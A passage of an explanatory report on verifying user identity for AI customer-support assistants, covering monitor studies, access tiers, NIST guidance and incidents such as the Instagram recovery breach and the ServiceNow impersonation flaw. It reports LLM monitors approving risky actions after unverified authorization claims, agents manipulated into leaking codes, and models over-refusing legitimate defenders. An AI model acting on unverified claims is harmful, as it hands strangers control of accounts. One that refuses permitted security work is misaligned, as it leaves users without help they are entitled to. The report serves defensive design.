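Removing the warning raised approval by a clearly measurable amount in seven of the nine open-weight models. The other two are not safer. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, approved almost nothing when nobody mentioned authorization and almost everything when somebody merely claimed to have it, with or without the warning.

I don't think the monitors in the right-hand column are entirely at fault, because a monitor that receives only the fact that an action is authorized can't recover information an earlier step discarded.

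Summarizing often loses the warning. Hu ran the marked notes through summarizing models and models that compress notes for storage, then had two other models judge whether the warning's meaning survived. The summarizers lost it in 10% to 13% of cases and the compressors in 36% to 90%, depending on the model. With a summarizer, a compressor and a monitor in sequence, the approval rate for risky actions rose from 0–5% to 57–81%.

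A more careful summarizer kept the wording of the warning 98% of the time, up from 59%, but the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. The warning had often moved to the end of the note, where it no longer clearly applied to the claim.

Hu also tried to fix this by instructing the monitor to count authorization only if someone had explicitly verified it. This removed the effect in two of the Qwen models and made it worse in a smaller one. Llama-3.1-8B started refusing many harmless actions even when the note described the authorization as verified. A builder could easily find that the instruction works on one model, then lose the benefit at the next model upgrade.

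These are mostly small models from 2024, with at most 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and one researcher wrote all 56 actions, so the exact percentages won't carry over to a current assistant. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is much newer than the rest, showed the largest shift. Hu also tried requests written by other researchers, and the effect on those was smaller. Averaged over nine open-weight monitors, an unsupported claim of authorization raised approval of harmful prompts from 15.6% to 29.8%, and of unsafe tool use from 53.0% to 73.5%.

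The firewall maker can fix this easily by having the sign-in system write the person's identity status into a separate field, and having the code that changes recovery emails read only that field. The way the summary describes the visitor would then have no effect on that code. Hu recommends attaching the status to the claim as structured data, but did not build or test such a system. The idea is similar to the ordinary practice of keeping permissions out of free text, so there is little reason to doubt that it would work.

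### When a claim counts against the person making it

Hu's table also shows an effect in the opposite direction. Llama-3.1-8B, acting as the monitor, approved 24.3% of risky actions when the note didn't mention authorization, but only 5.2% when it included an unverified claim of authorization.

Campbell and colleagues studied student defenders whose legitimate prompts models often refused. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that included a claim of authorization, such as a mention of being on the defending team, and 11.6% of those that didn't. Among prompts containing a word like "exploit", they refused 50.0% of those with such a claim and 28.7% of those without.

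To check whether the students who mentioned their authorization were asking for riskier things, the researchers used a model to remove the claim from the prompts while keeping the technical request. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%. If that result is right, the claim itself accounts for about four-fifths of the gap. The researchers suggest that a justification may signal to the model that the request is sensitive, or that the model may have learned in training that people who say they are authorized are often trying to trick it.

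The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it seem. They indicate that only a little over 100 of the prompts contained a claim, so the fall from 21.8% to 13.7% amounts to about ten refusals. The rewriting also sometimes changed more than the claim. In the published example, a tool to train "our cyber athletes" became one to enhance "our skills". In a sample of 200 responses, the automatic counter classed 50% as refusals, while human readers classed 35%. All three models date from 2024. The two studies from September 2026 include newer models but tested different situations, so they don't show whether a current assistant would still penalize a customer for mentioning their job.

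Taken at face value, the refusals are an overreaction even if the models were right to treat the claim as evidence that the person is an attacker. In the invented example, the claim raised *p* from 0.001 to 0.0015. That should change the assistant's behaviour only for responses with a threshold between those two numbers, and none of the firewall maker's six responses has one. A doubled refusal rate would make sense only if attackers made the claim far more often than honest people do.

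A builder therefore can't predict whether a claim will make a model more or less willing to help. The same sentence may get a stranger's request approved in one system and an administrator's question refused in another. This is a good reason to test the assistant on pairs of requests that differ only in the claim, and to look into any difference in how it treats them.

### What OpenAI tells its models

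AI developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and a support assistant built on such a model inherits them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the developer (here, the firewall maker), then instructions from the user. The application, not the model, assigns these roles to each message. So a message from a customer who claims to be one of the firewall maker's engineers still carries only a user's authority.

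The ranking determines whose instructions take priority, but it doesn't establish who the user is, which the firewall maker needs to know before changing a recovery email. The document comes closest to addressing identity in its worked examples. In one, someone who says they run a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The model should take this at face value and list common methods without detailed instructions, though OpenAI accepts that a shoplifter could misuse the answer. In another, a user gives his age and family situation and asks the model to change his vote. The model may give general arguments but should not tailor them to him, because otherwise someone could pose as another person to get a message tailored to sway them.

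These examples differ in what a person could gain by lying. Someone who poses as a shopkeeper gets a general list that would do little harm whoever had it, whereas someone who poses as a voter gets a persuasive message aimed at someone else. This is roughly the reasoning behind the decision rule, though OpenAI doesn't put it in those terms.

Under other rules in the document, the model should also assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous and nothing else forbids an answer, and it should not ask users about their intent to decide whether to refuse. Their replies would not help it tell honest people from dishonest ones, since both would say the same thing. The standard is much stricter for private data. The model should not share the data or open new access to it "without explicit authorization", and OpenAI counts approving an authentication connection as opening access.

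One of the examples could mislead a builder. A user asks the model to follow security instructions on a company wiki, but the page contains instructions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. The model is supposed to stop and ask the user to confirm. This protects a genuine employee from a tampered page, but it doesn't stop an impostor, who will simply confirm. When the request would change who controls an account, a second "yes" from the same unidentified person is no evidence of who they are.

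OpenAI has since revised these rules. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises, which could include many claims about identity. The same month, OpenAI's *Changelog* announced two access tiers for "approved defenders" doing security work under explicit authorization. For its riskier services, then, the company relies on approving people beforehand rather than on what they type in the chat.

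A vendor's code can write into the developer's message that the visitor has not signed in. The model then receives that fact from a source that outranks anything the visitor types, which makes the assistant more likely to behave sensibly in conversation. This does not replace checks in the tools themselves, because a visitor can still talk a model out of an instruction.

### When to take people at their word

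An assistant should still consider what people say about themselves, because a claim that doesn't prove who someone is can show what they need. Someone who says they are the administrator probably wants the administrator's chapter of the manual, not the one for ordinary staff. The assistant can share that chapter even if the claim may be false, because anyone can download it.

The claim can also change *b*, the benefit of an answer to a legitimate asker, without changing *p*. For the documented reset done at the device, *u* is 0.001 and the threshold was 0.17 with *b* at 1. Most honest people who say they are locked out really are, and getting back in may be worth 20 units to them. They may also have no quick way to prove anything, so they would lose most of that benefit if refused. With *b* at 20, the threshold rises to 20/25, or 0.8. An assistant that hesitated over a casual question about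 resets should therefore answer readily when the person describes an emergency, even though an attacker could describe the same one.

This reasoning would be dangerous if applied to changes of account control, where *b* is only what the person loses by waiting for a check, however urgent their story, and the loss from believing a false claim is large. Urgency is also easy to invent. A builder can test each response by asking whether the vendor would mind if an attacker got it by typing the same sentence. If not, the assistant can accept the sentence without asking for proof, which would only annoy people.

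One objection is that accepting a person's claims in small matters makes those claims harder to question later. An assistant that has addressed someone as the practice's administrator for ten messages may be less likely to ask for proof in the next one, and its summary will probably describe the person as the administrator. Careful wording avoids most of this. "If you manage the firewall, the setting is under Administrators" gives a real administrator the information they need without putting on record that the person is one. If a later request depends on who the person is, the assistant can offer a way to sign in.

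## Giving more help to people who have signed in

Signing in gives the vendor evidence that a typed claim can't, and the vendor has to decide how much help to give based on that evidence. The firewall maker needs four access tiers, which are levels of help that depend on how strongly a person has proved their identity.

An anonymous visitor has not proved who they are, but the assistant can still give them every answer with a high threshold: published facts, guidance that strengthens protection, and the documented reset done at the device. It should not open any customer's record for them or confirm that an address has an account.

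Someone who has signed in, such as the dental practice's receptionist, controls a login that belongs to one of the firm's customers. They can ask about their own support cases, licences and orders, and have the assistant open a new case.

A signed-in person counts as an administrator only if they hold that role on the account the request concerns. An IT contractor might work for thirty offices and be the administrator for only twenty-nine of them, so the vendor's code has to check the person's role on the account for every request. Administrators can ask about firewall versions, settings and sign-in logs, and have the assistant make changes that are easy to undo.

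An administrator who has just passed a step-up check has given fresh, stronger proof of identity for one particular action. The assistant should change who controls an account or unlock a firewall remotely only for administrators at this tier, and the extra access should end once the action is finished.

Each tier combines authentication with authorization, so a receptionist with an excellent security key remains a signed-in customer.

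| Request | Anonymous visitor | Signed-in customer | Administrator of the account | Administrator after a step-up check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: turn on MFA | explains the setting | explains the setting | also lists administrators who lack MFA | makes MFA compulsory for all administrators |
| B: this week's flaw | lists the affected versions | also names the models the practice owns | checks the practice's firewall and offers the update | same as for any administrator |
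| C: lost firewall password | explains the reset done at the device | also opens a support case | offers the step-up check | unlocks the firewall remotely |
| D: new recovery email | explains where to change it | explains where to change it | offers the step-up check | starts the change |

The assistant can help more with request C because the practice has two logins. A manager who has forgotten the firewall's password can often still sign in to the online account, and the vendor can use that login as proof of identity. Someone who has lost both logins needs account recovery. For request D, the assistant only starts the change, because the vendor should also check the change itself.

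A vendor could add more tiers, but each one has to unlock something that the tier below doesn't. Otherwise customers go through a check for nothing.

### How identity reaches the assistant

The assistant shouldn't work out who someone is from the conversation. Identity should arrive by a separate route, in four steps.

1. The person signs in on a page that belongs to the identity system, the software that manages the vendor's logins. The password never enters the chat.
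2. The identity system issues an access token, a digital record that lets an application act for that person. It typically identifies the person, the application and the services the application may use, and it expires. A digital signature lets other systems detect a forged one.
3. The code around the model keeps the token. When the model outputs a request to look up a firewall's version, the code attaches the token and sends both on. The model can pick the firewall, but it can't pick whose permissions apply.
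4. The system that holds the data checks the token, looks up what this person may see, and either returns the record or refuses.

An attacker who manipulates the model into requesting another customer's record gets nothing, because the data system makes the final decision on access and never receives the conversation.

*Authorization and Identity Governance Inside AI Agents* (ashwinijwaghmare7, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, recommends delegated permissions for anything a user asks for, so that the software can do only what the user could do. Application permissions, which belong to the software itself, are for background jobs. The post lists as a common mistake giving the assistant one powerful login with access to every customer's data and relying on written instructions to tell the model whom to help, because a model interprets requests and can't reliably enforce a rule.

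The sample code in the same post can let in an unverified claim. The agent passes the user's sign-in name as plain text to a separate workflow, which looks up that name's groups and approves or refuses the request. If the model fills in the name from the chat, a stranger who types the administrator's address will pass. The name has to come from the sign-in session, where the visitor can't edit it. The workflow also accepts the requested action as an input but doesn't use it in the decision, so anyone in the approved group passes for every action. A builder who adapts the sample should fix both problems.

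### Choosing how strong each check should be

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's method for matching checks to risks, and replaces an edition from 2020. The guidelines bind US federal agencies, but private vendors are free to borrow from them.

Under NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, an organisation lists its groups of users and considers what an impostor could do with each group's permissions. At a water treatment plant, for example, technicians, auditors and system administrators each get a separate assessment. The organisation rates the possible harm as low, moderate or high, uses the rating to pick a starting level of identity checking, and adjusts that level if the checks would cause trouble, such as shutting out legitimate users. It has to document the adjustment and keep measuring the results.

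The guidelines have separate scales for authentication and for identity proofing, which establishes who someone is when they enrol. The authentication scale is the more useful one for support. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* defines three levels, AAL1 to AAL3:

| | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | one factor, such as a password | two factors | two factors, including a cryptographic key that cannot leave its device |
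| Resistance to phishing | optional | vendor must offer it | compulsory |
| Longest session | 30 days | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| Longest idle time | no set limit | 1 hour | 15 minutes |

A sign-in method is phishing-resistant if a fake website can't collect the proof of identity and reuse it. Security keys meet this standard because they respond only to the site where their owner registered them, but one-time codes don't, since people can type them into the wrong page.

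The anonymous tier needs no assurance level. Signed-in customers should probably have to meet AAL2, because support cases contain names, addresses and phone numbers, and NIST requires at least AAL2 when agencies put personal information online. Administrators can stay at AAL2 too, but the firewall maker should require them to use a phishing-resistant method, not just offer one. NIST requires federal agencies to do the same for their own staff.

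AAL3 may be too strict a step-up check for a small office. NIST associates it with highly sensitive information and with privileged access whose misuse could cause a major incident, which fits a hospital group better than a dental practice. AAL3 also excludes synced passkeys, which are sign-in keys that are copied between a person's devices, such as a phone and laptop. An office manager who has to use a single hardware key will eventually lose it and need account recovery, which is usually less secure. For small customers, a fresh sign-in with a synced passkey seems a reasonable compromise, and the firm can reserve AAL3 for customers that a breach would harm most.

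A step-up check has to be recent as well as strong. NIST uses the term for raising a session to a higher authentication level, but an administrator who signed in at AAL3 this morning may have left the desk since. The firewall maker should ask the administrator to authenticate again before a change of control, whatever the session's current level.

NIST also lets a service consider signs of fraud, such as a connection from an unexpected location, when deciding whether to add checks. These signs never replace an authentication factor or raise the assurance level.

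The scale for identity proofing transfers less well. NIST places people with administrator access to servers or security data at its highest level, which should withstand skilled forgery of identity documents. But a genuine passport wouldn't show that the dental practice had put that person in charge of the firewall. The vendor needs a record of the customer's decision to do so, such as an invitation from an existing administrator.

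### Azure, Cisco and AWS

Azure Copilot, the assistant in the console for Microsoft's cloud services, is a nearly textbook example of an assistant that acts with the user's permissions. It can access only resources the user can already reach and take only actions the user may perform. It must ask for confirmation before changing anything. The customer's existing rules still apply, including locks that protect important resources from changes and a system that grants powerful roles for a limited time.

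The confirmation protects the user from the model's mistakes, such as misunderstanding which server to delete, but it doesn't verify the user's identity. The assistant also relies on the customer's permissions, even when they are set wrongly. If a company has accidentally made its receptionist an administrator, she may never find the menus that show she has this access, but the assistant will answer whatever she asks.

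Customers can reach Cisco's support assistant from Webex, the company's separate chat product. Their Webex email address must be the primary address on their Cisco.com profile, and Cisco uses the match to find the Cisco.com user ID that determines which cases they can see. Anyone who controls a person's Webex login can therefore read that person's cases, so the vendor should secure the chat login to the same standard as the portal login.

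Cisco's group chats raise a further difficulty because people other than the asker can read the answers. When a customer opens a chat room for a case, everyone on the case's email copy list joins automatically, including people who have no access to the case itself. Cisco tells the customer who those people are. If the customer later wants to add someone else without access, the assistant asks for explicit approval. This is a fair compromise for hardware faults, where a customer may want an outside contractor in the room. For security-sensitive answers, it is safer to reply privately to the person whose permissions the assistant used.

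Amazon Q's answers about a customer's network weaknesses depend on both the scanning service and the person's permissions. Other vendors should copy the scanning requirement, because it lets customers decide whether an assistant should discuss their weaknesses at all. But AWS requires only permission to chat with Q, which a company might give to all its staff, so other vendors should also require permission to read the findings. AWS offers the same answers in chat applications outside its console, and switching channels can interfere with identifying the person in ways that are hard to notice.

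### An agent that lost its users' identities

Coronado (2026) reported such a case on Microsoft's support forum in March, in *OAuth Identity Passthrough Not Supported for Foundry Agents Published to M365 Copilot*. The agent ran on Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI agents, and used a tool server that checked each user's role. This worked in Foundry's test area because the server received each user's own token. After the agent was published to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, the server received a single identity that belonged to the project, and users got an apology instead of an answer.

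A Microsoft moderator said that the published agent used a different protocol, which did not forward the user's token. The limitation also applied to Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat product, and to any other channel built on the same framework. Microsoft had documented it mainly for Teams, and the moderator had no date for a fix.

Coronado's server refused the shared identity, which led to false refusals that people noticed at once. If the server had accepted it, every user would have had access to whatever the project could reach. The agent would have appeared to work, and probably nobody would have complained.

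The moderator suggested several workarounds. In one, the agent passes the user's ID or email address to the server, which checks it. The moderator conceded that this was weaker than a token. It is safe only if ordinary code takes the ID from the channel's own sign-in, because an ID written by the model is unverified. Another was to pass a short-lived token that a separate service validates and exchanges for a real one, which takes more work but keeps the decision with the identity system. A team with strict requirements could also stay on the channel that forwards tokens.

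A builder can look for this fault before launch by signing in to each channel as two people with different roles, making a request as each, and checking which names appear in the data system's log. If both requests appear under one name, the tiers aren't working in that channel.

### Verified access for security professionals

AI developers also use tiers for security professionals, many of whom faced high refusal rates in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

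OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It then added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the two current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue reduces refusals on some general models for defensive work such as analysing malware. Red, which only organisations can apply for, adds specialised security models for authorised attacks on systems that the customer owns or has permission to test. OpenAI relaxes the standard safeguards on its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only for Red users.

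Individual applicants for Blue must be adults with a paid plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key. OpenAI does not accept a synced passkey in place of the key, and passing all the checks does not guarantee approval. Existing users had until 1 October to comply. The required security setting also turns off password sign-in, codes sent by email or text, and ordinary email recovery, so someone who loses every key may lose the account for good. The rules are probably this strict because an approved account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one.

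Approved users then have to turn on the reduced refusals. In Codex, OpenAI's coding app, the standard safeguards apply until they do. This is similar to a step-up tier, where a person has extra access only while they need it.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October. Defense Access is open to organisations and to individuals, who prove their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them, and each can have up to 75 approved users. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews applications with the US government. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand is currently slowing Red Team decisions. Organisations with Defense Access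 must already use multi-factor authentication, and from 15 December it must be phishing-resistant.

Anthropic prefers evidence from sources its staff can check independently, such as a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, because the applicant controls both. OpenAI makes an organisation's application answers part of its contract. This doesn't verify the answers, but it gives an honest firm a reason to be careful and gives OpenAI a remedy if they are false.

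Neither programme solves the firewall maker's problem directly. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak in customer-facing products and refers companies that want to use it there to a separate partner programme. Anthropic accepts applications for some security products, but only if their users cannot prompt the model, which rules out a support assistant for now. The firewall maker's assistant will therefore run with standard safeguards and may refuse some legitimate questions about hardening a network. Most product support doesn't need more than that, and Anthropic's generally available models can already help with patching known flaws. A customer who does need more can use the vendor's public documentation in their own workspace, if OpenAI or Anthropic has approved it.

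Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants keep using its ordinary models and reapply after seven days. The firewall maker should do much the same for a visitor who fails to sign in.

### Stolen sessions, insiders and shared logins

The most serious objection to tiers is that a thief may not need to sign in. After someone signs in, the website gives their browser a session secret, usually a cookie, so they don't have to prove who they are on every page. If malware copies an administrator's secret, the thief appears to be the administrator and gets the administrator's tier.

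The step-up check exists mainly for this case. To illustrate its effect with invented figures, suppose a thief holds one administrator session in 100,000. Thieves ask for a new recovery email in half of those sessions, while real administrators do so in one session in a thousand. About one in 200 of the people asking is then a thief, so *p* is 0.005, more than ten times the 0.0004 threshold for that change. Stolen sessions are rare overall but much more common among the requests that thieves care about. If 99% of administrators and 1% of thieves can pass the step-up check, *p* falls to about 0.00005 among those who pass, and the vendor can go ahead.

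The thief can still read whatever the administrator could, so the vendor should also limit how long a stolen secret works. NIST's *Session Management* describes an emerging technique that binds a session to a device, so a copied secret is useless elsewhere. If a service detects possible fraud during a session, the document recommends asking the person to sign in again, ending the session or alerting support staff. Under its rules, a valid access token is not evidence that the person is present, because the token can outlive the session. An assistant that reaches a sensitive step an hour into a job should therefore stop and ask the person to authenticate again.

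Insiders are a different problem because they pass every check honestly. An office manager who expects to lose their job next week has a real login and a real security key, and no sign-in method can detect what they intend to do. But an assistant that acts with the manager's permissions adds little risk, because it can do little for them that they couldn't do through the console's menus. Its actions are also recorded under the manager's name, which wouldn't happen if the assistant used a shared identity. Customers can reduce the risk further by giving fewer people the administrator role. In its two higher tiers, Anthropic similarly caps the number of users and requires the organisation to run background checks.

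Small customers often share one login. The dental practice's manager, its owner and an outside IT contractor may all use the same password, and the second factor may go to the owner's phone. NIST acknowledges that its levels protect against credential theft but not willing sharing, and that few technical controls can detect sharing. When people share a login, the vendor loses its record of who did what, and the contractor may still know the password a year after the contract ends.

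Refusing to serve such customers would punish the people least able to fix the problem, and the practice did authorise everyone who shares the login. It is better to make separate logins free and quick to create, and to have the assistant suggest them when an administrator asks about MFA. In the meantime, the step-up check helps because it requires a device as well as the password everyone knows. If the owner holds the phone or key, the former contractor can't change the recovery email. The manager can't either while the owner is on holiday, so the practice should register a second person's device in advance.

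### Buyers and researchers without an account

Some people with good reasons to ask have no account. An office choosing a firewall may want to know whether the product supports security keys, how long the vendor provides updates and how it announces flaws. These answers belong in the anonymous tier, because requiring a login would withhold published facts from people trying to buy a safer product. NIST's guidance supports this lighter treatment, noting that someone who makes a guest payment without creating an account may need less checking than other users of the same system.

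Outside researchers, who look for flaws in products and report them, have a stronger complaint. They may ask detailed questions that resemble an attacker's, and their work protects every customer. But they rarely need another customer's data, and they can test a firewall they own. They mostly need the address and rules for reporting a flaw, which the assistant should give to anyone without asking for an account. A researcher who wants unpublished technical detail can talk to the vendor's security staff, who can check the person's public record of past findings. If a vendor gets many such requests, it could set up its own verified tier for researchers, much as OpenAI and Anthropic have done for individuals.

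## Checking account changes outside the conversation

Access tiers determine who may ask to change who controls an account, but they protect the account only if every route to that change runs the checks. In spring 2026, one check failed in Meta's recovery tool for Instagram, and strangers took over thousands of accounts. Outsiders know a lot about the case because Meta had to report it to state attorneys general.

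### The Instagram recovery tool

Meta had been presenting AI as an answer to long-standing complaints about its account support. Its *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) credited AI with making recovery faster and simpler. It also reported that the relative success rate of hacked-account recovery rose by more than 30% that year in the US and Canada.

Meta rolled out its AI support assistant on 19 March 2026, promising that it would fix account problems from start to finish and typically respond in under five seconds (Meta, 2026). The assistant could reset passwords and update profile settings on Facebook, and Instagram was to follow. Meta also began offering it to people who couldn't log in, starting with selected cases in the US and Canada.

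The tool that failed, High Touch Support, used AI to help people locked out of Instagram. Meta explained the failure in a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June. People could ask the tool to send a password-reset link to an email address they provided. The system should have rejected any address that did not match the one on file, but it did not check this properly and sent links to addresses unconnected to the account. Anyone who received a link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on MFA.

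According to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach dates from 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May, 44 days later. The entry lists 20,225 people affected, which is best read as a maximum. Meta counted accounts where someone had reset the password through the tool, the owner had no MFA, and a stranger had probably logged in. It told Nebraska that its count of 37 users there was an upper bound, because some of the logins may have been by the real owners. SecurityWeek points out that the same is true of the total.

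Internal Meta documents seen by The New York Times give a larger figure. The Star's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026), which carries the Times's reporting, gives roughly 34,000 accounts affected, of which 20,000 were breached and more than 3,500 had their user names changed. MFA may explain much of the gap between 34,000 and 20,000. Accounts with MFA were also targeted with password resets, according to a correction to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the hackers said their method failed against any account with MFA, and judged that even codes sent by text message, the weakest kind of MFA Instagram offers, would probably have blocked it.

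Meta turned off the tool on the day it discovered the abuse and cancelled the outstanding reset links. It required a security check on the affected accounts and told their owners to choose new passwords. It promised to fix the address comparison before relaunching the tool, and to review similar recovery processes across its platforms. Meta notified users on 19 June, according to the Maine entry.

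Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), summarising the same internal documents, reports that Meta paused only the recovery experiment and kept its wider AI support. In September, Meta's *Customer support* page still offered password resets and help for some logged-out people, but the page is undated and doesn't mention High Touch Support. Meta does not appear to have announced a relaunch of that tool, and no regulator appears to have announced action over the breach, though either could have happened without an announcement.

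### A broken check or a persuaded model

Meta said the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the fault was in a separate piece of code. But in Reuters' *Analysis-High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), several outside experts described the attack as a form of prompt injection, which means feeding a model text that overrides what its operator wants. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as vulnerable to trickery.

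Only Meta could read the code and the logs, but it was spending heavily on AI and had an interest in blaming something else. The experts had no such interest, but they commented between 1 and 3 June, before Meta had explained the fault. Meta's account of what broke is more likely to be right. If the system never properly compared the addresses, nobody had to persuade the model of anything, and an ordinary web form connected to the same code would also have sent the link. The scale fits this explanation, although it would also fit a persuasive message that worked every time. Nobody has published the conversations, which might settle the question.

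The claim "functioned as intended" is harder to accept, because Meta had let an AI tool start a password reset for someone who had given no proof of identity, and relied on a single comparison elsewhere to stop misuse. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls". That describes the design fairly, even if no one persuaded the model.

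Both explanations also point to the same fix. A working comparison would have prevented the model from sending a link to a stranger even if it had been completely fooled. Without that check, the only defence left at that step was the model's ability to detect the deception. MFA, which also ran outside the conversation, gives some evidence that such checks work. The tool apparently sent resets for accounts with and without MFA, but those with MFA stayed closed because the sign-in system still required a second proof.

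### An impersonated employee and a leaked code

ServiceNow's Virtual Agent is a chat assistant for people who use IT help desks and other internal services at large organisations. In January 2026 ServiceNow disclosed a flaw in Virtual Agent, CVE-2025-12420. According to the company's advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), someone who had not signed in could impersonate another user and do anything that user was entitled to do.

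AppOmni, the security company whose researcher Aaron Costello found the flaw, reported that an attacker needed only an employee's email address to impersonate that employee. Knowles (2026), in *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*, adds that the attacker could also impersonate administrators and trigger actions by AI agents under the impersonated accounts. The system did not check that the person in the chat controlled the account behind the address.

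This flaw apparently did no damage, as The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. ServiceNow fixed most of the copies it hosts on 30 October 2025 and supplied patches to customers who run their own. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the official record, lists a publication date of 12 January 2026, more than ten weeks later.

Letting an assistant act only with the user's permissions is a weak safeguard if the system misidentifies the user. In this case, ServiceNow's agents could act under a particular user's identity, but the system had misidentified that user. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* classifies the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", a category for software that runs with more power than its job needs. Besides checking identity properly, a vendor can therefore reduce the damage from a mistaken identity by giving its agents fewer powers.

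The evidence about one-time codes is much thinner. Renascence's *AI Customer Service Agents Vulnerable to MFA Bypass, OTP Theft* (2026), a consultancy's September news brief, describes research in which AI customer-service agents could be manipulated into bypassing MFA and revealing one-time codes. The brief relies on two security news sites and doesn't include the researchers' names, the products involved or a success rate, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

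If the report is accurate, the assistant could reveal the codes because no safeguard kept it from reading them. The identity system should send the code straight to the registered device, accept it on its own page, and tell the assistant only whether the person passed. This also avoids getting customers used to typing codes into a chat box, a habit that may lead them to type codes into a fake one.

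### The confused deputy

Security researchers call this kind of failure the confused deputy. A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the person directing it and uses that authority for them without establishing that they are entitled to it. The computer scientist Norm Hardy introduced the name in 1988 with the example of a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a protected folder, where it recorded usage statistics. Users could also tell it where to save debugging notes. One user gave the name of a file in that folder that held billing records, and the compiler overwrote them, even though the user had no permission to change the file.

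Meta's tool was in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It could start a reset for any eligible Instagram account, but the visitor had no authority over any of them. The visitor supplied both the account name and the email address, much as Hardy's user supplied the file name.

A support assistant is especially easy to put in this position because it receives everything as text. The customer's question, a claim to be the owner and a sentence from a manual all go into the same input, and nothing in it reliably shows which words have authority.

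One remedy is to have the assistant act with the signed-in user's own permissions, as in the access tiers, so that it has no extra authority to misuse. But some tasks need more authority than that. Someone who is locked out has no working permissions for the assistant to use, and changing a recovery email can lock out the other administrators, so one administrator's permission is arguably not enough. For these tasks, the vendor has to check each action separately.

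### The assistant proposes and fixed code decides

The assistant may propose an account change, but fixed code should decide whether to make it. Fixed code is ordinary software that always gives the same result for the same inputs. It should base its decision on the identity system's record, never on the text of the chat.

Some information has to come from the chat, such as a new email address. The code can treat that address as part of the request, but not as evidence of who made it. Meta's tool sent the link to the address the visitor gave, and the failed comparison meant that the system also accepted that address, in effect, as the owner's. The firewall maker can avoid this by building the reset tool without an address field. The model supplies only the account, and the code sends the link to the address on file, so there is no comparison for a programmer to get wrong.

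A vendor starting from scratch should put the check inside the system that creates reset links, where it would cover every route to a password reset, including any that another team builds later. Meta promised to repair the check at the "Instagram recovery entry point", which is one of possibly several routes. That repair would fix this tool, and Meta's wider review may extend the check to any others.

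Fixed code is still a good way to check account changes, even though Meta's failure was in fixed code. Anyone who finds a mistake in the code can exploit it, but a programmer can find this kind of mistake with a single test, by asking the system to send a link to an unregistered address and seeing whether it refuses. Once repaired, the check gives the same answer however the visitor words the request, whereas a model that refuses the test message may still accept a reworded version.

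The code should also refuse when it can't get an answer. If the identity system is down, the change waits until it is back.

### Request D, check by check

The dental practice's office manager types request D into the assistant: "Please change the recovery email on our company's account." The firewall maker's code could handle it as follows.

1. The assistant asks for the new address and calls a tool that can only propose changes. The code saves a pending change with the account and the new address, and leaves the account as it was.
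2. The code asks the identity system who has signed in. If the request came from the public help page, the answer is nobody, and the code returns that reason with a link to the sign-in page.
3. The code checks whether this person is an administrator of this account. The practice's receptionist gets no further, and the assistant can tell her that an administrator has to make the request.
4. The identity system opens its own page, shows the exact change and asks for a fresh proof of identity, such as a passkey. The approval covers only this change and expires within minutes. If anyone edits the address afterwards, the manager has to approve it again.
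5. The code sends a confirmation link to the new address, to catch typing errors.
6. The code notifies the old address and the practice's other administrators, gives them a way to object, and holds the change for a waiting period.
7. If nobody objects, the code confirms that the manager is still an administrator, changes the address and records who asked, who approved and when.

The page in step 4 protects against the assistant's mistakes as well as against thieves. If the assistant misreads the address, or text planted in a document alters it, the manager sees the real proposal before approving it. Ordinary code should therefore generate the page from the saved proposal, not from the assistant's summary.

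Step 5 confirms only that someone can read mail sent to the new address. A thief can do that as easily as the owner, so the step does not verify identity. It would not have protected Meta, because the strangers controlled the addresses they supplied.

The notice in step 6 works only if someone reads it, and letting the recipient object creates another risk. A thief who controls the old mailbox could keep cancelling the owner's attempts to replace it. An objection should therefore pause the change and send the case to trained staff, who should also use evidence from outside the chat.

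Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on the customer. In the earlier example of stolen sessions, the step-up check left *p*, the share of askers who are attackers, at about 0.00005. With *u* at 0.5 for this change and *L* at 5,000, the expected loss per request is 0.00005 × 0.5 × 5,000, or 0.125 units. If notice and a day's wait let enough owners object to bring *u* down to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.05, a saving of 0.075 units. If a typical honest administrator would lose more than that from a day's delay, the practice would be better off with a notice and a short wait. For the hospital, which would lose 400,000 units in a takeover, the same wait saves 6 units and is clearly worthwhile. The vendor could let each customer set the period, provided that shortening it goes through the same checks.

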